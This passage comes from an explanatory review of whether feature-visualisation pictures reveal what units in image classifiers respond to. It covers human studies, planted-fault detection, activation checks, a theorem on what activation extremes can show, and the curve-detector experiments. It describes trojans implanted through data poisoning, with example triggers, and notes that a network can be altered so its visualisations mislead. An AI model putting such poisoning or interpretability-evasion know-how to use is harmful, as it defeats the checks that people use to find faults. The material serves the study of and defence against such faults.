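These scores are far above those in the 2021 study, but Görgün and colleagues report no results for people who saw no pictures or only photographs. If people could have scored 83 per cent without help, as in the pilot, most of their success did not depend on the pictures. The differences between methods are also small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the classes and 126 for the inner neurons, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO three answers and eight answers respectively.

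### Liking a picture, naming it and predicting with it

Görgün and colleagues' main study, with 58 participants, measured something else. It had three parts:

1. People saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected it.
2. People saw real image patches that strongly activated an inner neuron, and rated how well each picture matched them.
3. People saw a picture of a class without its name, and described it in a word or a short phrase. A language model then scored how close the description was to the class name.

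VITAL did best on all three parts. In the third, its median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of MACO and DeepInversion, and its worst pictures scored close to 0.5, while theirs scored about 0.25.

The second part favours VITAL because the method builds its pictures to produce the same activations as patches like these. The third is the most convincing, since people had no hint of the right answer. It shows that they can tell what a VITAL picture depicts. But if a classifier recognised huskies by the snow behind them, people's descriptions of a clear husky picture would score very well, and the picture would still mislead anyone who used it to predict how the classifier would label a husky on a beach.

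People's ratings and descriptions of the pictures are useful for ruling out visualisation methods, because a picture that nobody can describe is unlikely to help anyone predict what a unit does. But they can't show that a description of the unit is accurate.

People's confidence is also a poor guide. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features of six vision transformers and rate how sure they were. They also asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where a feature was active. People were most confident about DINOv2, a network trained without labels, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But of the six networks, DINOv2 had the features that people located least accurately and whose descriptions agreed least from person to person.

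Researchers still often judge new methods by eye. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* does so for its pictures of features in diffusion models, on the grounds that there is no accepted measure of human interpretability.

### Finding faults planted in a network

If a network has learned to respond to something that isn't in a collection of photographs, no search of the collection will find it. None of these tasks can reveal this weakness, since they all use photographs from ImageNet. To test whether optimised images can help in this situation, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in a ResNet50 and checked whether people could discover them (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*).

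A planted fault, or trojan, makes the network give a wrong label whenever a certain trigger appears. The researchers created 12 of them by altering a small share of the training data, and there were three types:

- Patches, such as a smiley emoji that makes the network label any photograph a bullfrog.
- Styles, such as a jellybean texture that turns a piggy bank into a ruler.
- Natural objects, such as a fork that makes the network see a cicada.

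The patch and style triggers worked on at least 82 per cent of test images, and the natural-object triggers on 31 to 43 per cent. The researchers had chosen the triggers, so they knew the right answer, which people studying ordinary units never do.

They compared nine ways of making images. Four were forms of feature visualisation, which parameterised the image with either Fourier coefficients or a CPPN and targeted either the wrongly assigned class or inner neurons. The inner neurons were the ten in the layer before the output whose activation, when doubled, raised the class's logit most. Most of the other five methods looked for a patch that would make the network give the wrong label when added to many different photographs.

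The study surveyed 1,000 people, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from every method. For each fault, people tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

The Fourier pictures were among the worst, and Casper and colleagues found no compelling evidence that they worked. The CPPN pictures of the class output were among the best. Both came from the same network and aimed at the same output, so the way a program represents an image can determine whether people notice a fault. The result also shows that judging feature visualisation as a whole by one recipe is risky, though most of the other studies have to do so.

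Pictures of inner neurons helped less than pictures of the class. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, and because pictures of ten neurons contain many distracting details. This is a problem for anyone trying to understand a network's behaviour by looking at its neurons one at a time.

With any single method, people picked the right trigger at most half the time on average, and no method worked for the style faults. The group that saw images from all nine methods did best, but not by a significant margin. Real faults may be harder to find, because networks tend to learn planted ones unusually strongly. The study tested only 12 faults, and choosing from eight options is much easier than an engineer's task of finding a fault without knowing what to look for.

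Still, this is the best evidence that optimised images can do something photographs can't. ImageNet photographs don't contain the smiley patch that Casper and colleagues used, so in an unaltered collection, the photographs that most strongly activate the bullfrog output would show little besides frogs. The researchers planted the fork fault differently, by relabelling training photographs that already contained forks. A search of those photographs might have found that fault too, but the study didn't make this comparison.

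### Pictures and photographs together

Defenders of feature visualisation say nobody should use the pictures alone. Olah and colleagues suggested showing them with dataset examples, and Fel and colleagues recommend MACO as one tool among several. On this view, testing the pictures against photographs is irrelevant, because the photographs make the pictures easier to understand and the pictures show which parts of the photographs matter.

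The 2021 study tested this combination. The group shown five photographs and four optimised pictures scored 66 to 67 per cent, no better than the groups shown only one kind. That counts against the defence, because people doing the covering task must judge which part of a photograph matters, and the combination should help with that.

This experiment doesn't settle whether the pictures help, though. The number of reference images stayed at nine, so the four pictures replaced four photographs. The blurred photographs gave no advantage either, which suggests that the task might not have detected a benefit even if there was one. Most importantly, the units were chosen at random, and for many of them the pictures probably suggested the same thing as the photographs, whereas a picture is most useful when it suggests something different.

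The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues comes closer to how researchers work. People saw a MACO picture, nine photographs that activated a feature, and heatmaps of where the feature was active in each photograph. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people, out of more than 15,000 collected. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, people's clicks on new photographs scored between 71 and 86, depending on the network, so people can learn a good deal from the combination. But everyone saw all three aids, and the heatmaps already mark the relevant part of each photograph, so we can't tell from the scores whether the MACO picture added anything.

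A fairer test would use units whose photographs and optimised picture suggest different things, such as a unit whose photographs all show baseballs but whose optimised picture shows only stripes. One group would see only the photographs, and another would see the photographs and the picture. Both would then predict whether the unit responds more strongly to a striped scarf or a plain white ball. If the defence is right, the group that saw the picture should choose the scarf more often. The network's activations would show whether that choice was correct.

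## Do the pictures describe how the network treats real images?

When people predict a unit's behaviour badly, the picture may be wrong or they may have misread it. Researchers can test the picture without participants by feeding it back into the network and checking whether it excites the unit in the same way as photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues ran this test on an ordinary GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes* (ICML 2024, preprint 2023). They also proved a limit on what anyone can learn about a function from its highest and lowest points.

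### Comparing activations layer by layer

A photograph of a cat might raise the "cat" logit by exciting neurons for paws, ears and fur in earlier layers. If a picture made for the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite many of the same neurons. Geirhos and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random, and make ten pictures for each class output with the 2017 method.
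2. Run the pictures through the network, along with photographs of each class that the network labels correctly.
3. In every layer, compare the activations from a picture with those from a photograph of the same class, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images rank the layer's neurons in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
4. Do the same for pairs of photographs from one class, and for pairs from different classes.

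The results for pairs of photographs set the scale. If s is the average correlation, the score for a layer is

(s for picture and photograph − s for different classes) / (s for the same class − s for different classes).

A picture scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of another class do. For example, the correlation in some layer might average 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and the "cat" picture. The picture's score is then (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

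The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some rise near the end is unavoidable, because the search raises the class output, and the layers just before that output must produce the activity that raises it.

A reviewer asked whether the pictures failed simply because they were unlike the training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recalculating both ends of the scale with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for networks, and NINCO contains only things that are not ImageNet classes. In both, photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a picture and photographs of its class did, except in the last few layers. An unfamiliar subject therefore does not fully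 explain the low scores. But a search can produce a picture much further from real data than any photograph, so the pictures may still have failed because they were unlike the training data.

### What a low score means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". They accept that a good picture could differ from photographs in low-level details, but they object that the difference continued into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects.

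The result is a good reason to distrust these class pictures as a guide to the network's intermediate steps, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The check covered one method on one network, and only for outputs in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues chose that layer because we know which class each output represents but not what an inner unit represents.

The comparison also depends on layout. GoogLeNet's largest layer contributed 802,816 values, one per neuron, so an eye on the left doesn't match an eye on the right. Pictures made with the 2017 method tend to have fragments scattered across them, unlike most photographs. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference is due to layout.

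There is a deeper problem if a picture is meant to isolate what causes a channel to respond. For example, one channel responds to stripes, but its dataset examples show baseballs. An ideal picture of its preferred stripes would contain no ball, glove or grass, so it would leave many of the neurons that respond to baseball photographs inactive and score lower for omitting things that don't affect the channel.

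A high score is weak evidence too, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check, but anyone who saw it would probably conclude, wrongly, that the unit detects cows. The photographs that activate a unit most would also pass, because they are photographs.

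### Methods that pass

Two later projects designed methods with this check in mind. Tagade and Rumbelow's *Prototype Generation* (2023) replied directly to Geirhos and colleagues. Its search adjusts pixels instead of Fourier coefficients. It first finds an image for which the network gives all classes roughly equal probability, then raises the logit of the chosen class while penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. It also applies random transformations at each step.

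They tested 11 classes on GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, comparing each picture's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class. The table gives the rank correlation for three of the classes, averaged over all layers of ResNet-18.

| Class | 2017 method | Tagade and Rumbelow |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito net | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Alaskan malamute | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Flute | 0.31 | 0.54 |

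By this measure, their pictures were closer to the class average than individual photographs were in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 147 of GoogLeNet's 224. These counts can overstate how closely the pictures resemble real images, because an average can be unlike any of the photographs that went into it. If two photographs give a pair of neurons the activations (5, 1) and (1, 5), the average is (3, 3). A picture that produces (3, 3) matches the average exactly, though neither photograph does. Tagade and Rumbelow also tuned their transformations to improve this kind of similarity, so the check was not an independent test. Still, the large improvement over the 2017 method shows that low scores are not inevitable for activation maximisation.

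*Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph and exaggerates what excites a unit, with a penalty that keeps activations in a chosen layer close to those the photograph originally produced. It confirmed that conventional visualisations score badly on the check, while its own images of a class scored higher than real photographs do when compared with each other. The activations drifted towards those of a conventional visualisation when the penalty was removed. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in the early layers but worse scores in the later ones.

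Starting from a photograph and penalising departures from it helps the resulting image pass a test of resemblance to photographs, but doesn't ensure that the network detected the added details in the original. When the researchers altered a photograph of an iguana to increase the outputs it had suppressed most, such as "school bus", the image changed a great deal. A viewer could wrongly infer that the network had detected something like a school bus in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend combining the method with attribution, so that the change shows only in areas that mattered to the unit in the original photograph.

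Görgün and colleagues compared the activations that generated pictures and photographs of five dog breeds produced in the layer just before ResNet50's output. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, the photographs formed five separate clusters. The Fourier method's pictures were all at one spot away from the clusters, while VITAL's were in the middle of the correct ones. DeepInversion's pictures were also in the correct clusters, but people would have difficulty seeing a dog in them. A picture can therefore produce activations similar to those of photographs without looking like a photograph to people, which is the same mismatch that makes fooling images possible.

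### What the highest and lowest points leave open

The theorem concerns what someone could learn from a perfect search. Let f be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for images whose pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. A perfect search would find the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, f_max and f_min. The task is to use these results to predict f(x) for some other image x.

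There is a trivial strategy, which is to predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image. The error can then never exceed half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no strategy based only on the extremes can guarantee anything better if f could be any function a neural network can compute. For every such f and every prediction rule D, there is another network function f′ with exactly the same extremes for which

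the largest error, max |f′(x) − D(x)|, is at least (f_max − f_min)/2.

Suppose an image has one pixel, whose value x lies between 0 and 1. The functions x⁸ and 1 − (1 − x)⁸ both have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest value, 1, at x = 1.

| x | x⁸ | 1 − (1 − x)⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 0.75 | 0.100 | 0.99998 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

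Someone who knows only the extremes can't tell which function produced them, or even whether f(0.5) is nearer the top or the bottom. Predicting f(0.5) = 0.5 gives an error of 0.496 for either function, and any other prediction gives a larger error for one of them.

The proof uses two simpler functions made of straight lines. One stays at the minimum until the halfway point and then rises to the maximum, while the other reaches the maximum by that point and stays there. The functions differ by the whole range at the halfway point, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. A large enough neural network can compute either function exactly.

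Knowing a limit on the slope of f can help. Suppose f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, and the slope is never steeper than 1. Then f has to be a straight line, and f(0.5) is 0.5. If the slope can reach 1.5, f(0.5) can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If it can reach 2, f(0.5) can be anything from 0 to 1, so knowing the extremes doesn't narrow it down. Image networks are unlikely to have a useful limit of this kind, since changes too small for people to see can completely change an output.

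Surprisingly, a perfectly linear unit is not always predictable either. With two pixels, the functions

0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01 and 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

are both highest at (1, 0), with a value of 1, and lowest at (0, 1), with a value of 0. At (1, 1) they equal 0.99 and 0.01. But this depends on the search ending in a corner of the permitted range. The earlier search with an L2 penalty and no such range ended at (3, 4), which were the unit's weights, and those weights predict its response to every image. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation can help in this way for linear functions. Deeper units are not linear, so their pictures don't reveal a list of weights that would predict everything else.

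### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the pictures describe a unit's behaviour, but it doesn't establish how often they are misleading. It is consistent with people's better-than-chance scores in the human studies, because the units they saw could happen to behave as they expected. For any unit that people read correctly, the theorem implies only that the same reading would be wrong for some other function with the same extremes.

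Geirhos and colleagues argue that their misleading counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but it is still unknown how likely training is to produce such functions. They looked for indirect evidence in 84 GoogLeNet units that people had already tried to interpret. They ran gradient ascent from photographs that strongly excited each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first few steps. People tended to interpret units better when the gradient turned less (rank correlation −0.36), which fits the idea that simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes. However, people's scores were unrelated to a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

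Tagade and Rumbelow reply, correctly, that every method of evaluation has the same weakness, since two networks can agree on a whole test set and disagree on the next image. Geirhos and colleagues say that their result extends to the photographs that activate a unit most, because two functions can share their top five or ten points and still differ elsewhere. But a random sample of photographs, unlike images chosen because they are exceptional, gives a statistical estimate of how a network treats other photographs of the same kind, even though it can't guarantee the response to any one of them.

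Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. They advise using feature visualisation to explore a network and form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with other methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends the pictures for countering confirmation bias. That is reasonable, since a picture can suggest an explanation the researcher hadn't thought of, which other experiments can then test.

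### The curve detectors

The most thorough example of such testing concerns ten neurons in 3b, a fairly early layer of GoogLeNet. Each neuron's optimised picture shows curves at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the neurons really detect curves, concentrating on neuron 379. When they optimised for pictures that differed from one another, every picture still showed curves. They recognised that these pictures might not represent the neuron's ordinary behaviour, so they turned to photographs.

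The neuron was active for only about 11 per cent of the image patches they sampled. The patches that excited it most contained curves like the one in its picture. Curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle activated it more weakly, and straight lines typically left it close to its threshold. Curves more than 45 degrees away from its preferred angle suppressed it most strongly. What the picture suggested therefore held across a wide range of activations, which the extremes alone can't establish.

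Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without knowing how strongly each one activated the neuron, so that his expectations would not bias him. He labelled each image as a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or unrelated. The labels matched different levels of activation well, but strong activations were rare. When the team weighted each level by how often it occurred and how large it was, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's average output. The team attributes much of the rest to curves too faint for Cammarata to notice and to the neuron responding to noisy images. That explanation is plausible, but 55 per cent on its own would be modest support for calling the neuron a curve detector.

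Many of the photographs that excited the neuron most showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. The team calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer had contributed to the response, and visualised those contributions. The results suggested that the neuron was responding to the curves in the photographs. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because it also relies on feature visualisation.

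Drawings provided a cleaner test, because they can show a curve without a clock. The team generated curves at many angles and degrees of curvature and measured the neuron's response. Simple drawings raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and the drawings that activated it most had an angle and curvature similar to those in the optimised picture. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The neuron also responded somewhat to a sharp corner if one side lay along the curve that activated it most, but the response grew as the team rounded the corner off. This is good evidence that the neuron responds more strongly to curves than to other shapes with edges at the same angle.

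The team also measured how all ten neurons responded to curves at different orientations in photographs. Each responded most strongly at its own angle, and its response weakened as the next neuron became active. *Curve Circuits* (2021) used the network's weights to explain how it detects curves, then applied the same ideas to build artificial curve neurons by hand. Their responses to drawn curves approximated those of the original neurons across a range of angles and radii.

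These tests provide the measurements between the extremes that are missing according to the theorem. In the one-pixel example, a single measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish x⁸ from 1 − (1 − x)⁸. Images have far more dimensions, so even the curve experiments sampled only a tiny part of what the network could receive. In those experiments, very small changes in a drawn curve's angle or curvature sometimes altered the response by several standard deviations. "Curve detector" is a good description of what the neuron usually does, but it doesn't predict every response.

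The results for curve neurons are compatible with the low scores that Geirhos and colleagues found in GoogLeNet's early layers. Those scores came from passing pictures made for whole classes, such as "cat", through the early layers. The curve pictures were made for neurons in an early layer, with fewer steps between the pixels and the neuron.

The curve neurons were also a favourable case, because curves are easy to draw and measure. Neuron 406 in the next layer, 4a, seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs suggested that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues say they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and that this is usually possible. They expected their detailed investigation of these ten neurons to take a week, but it took months.
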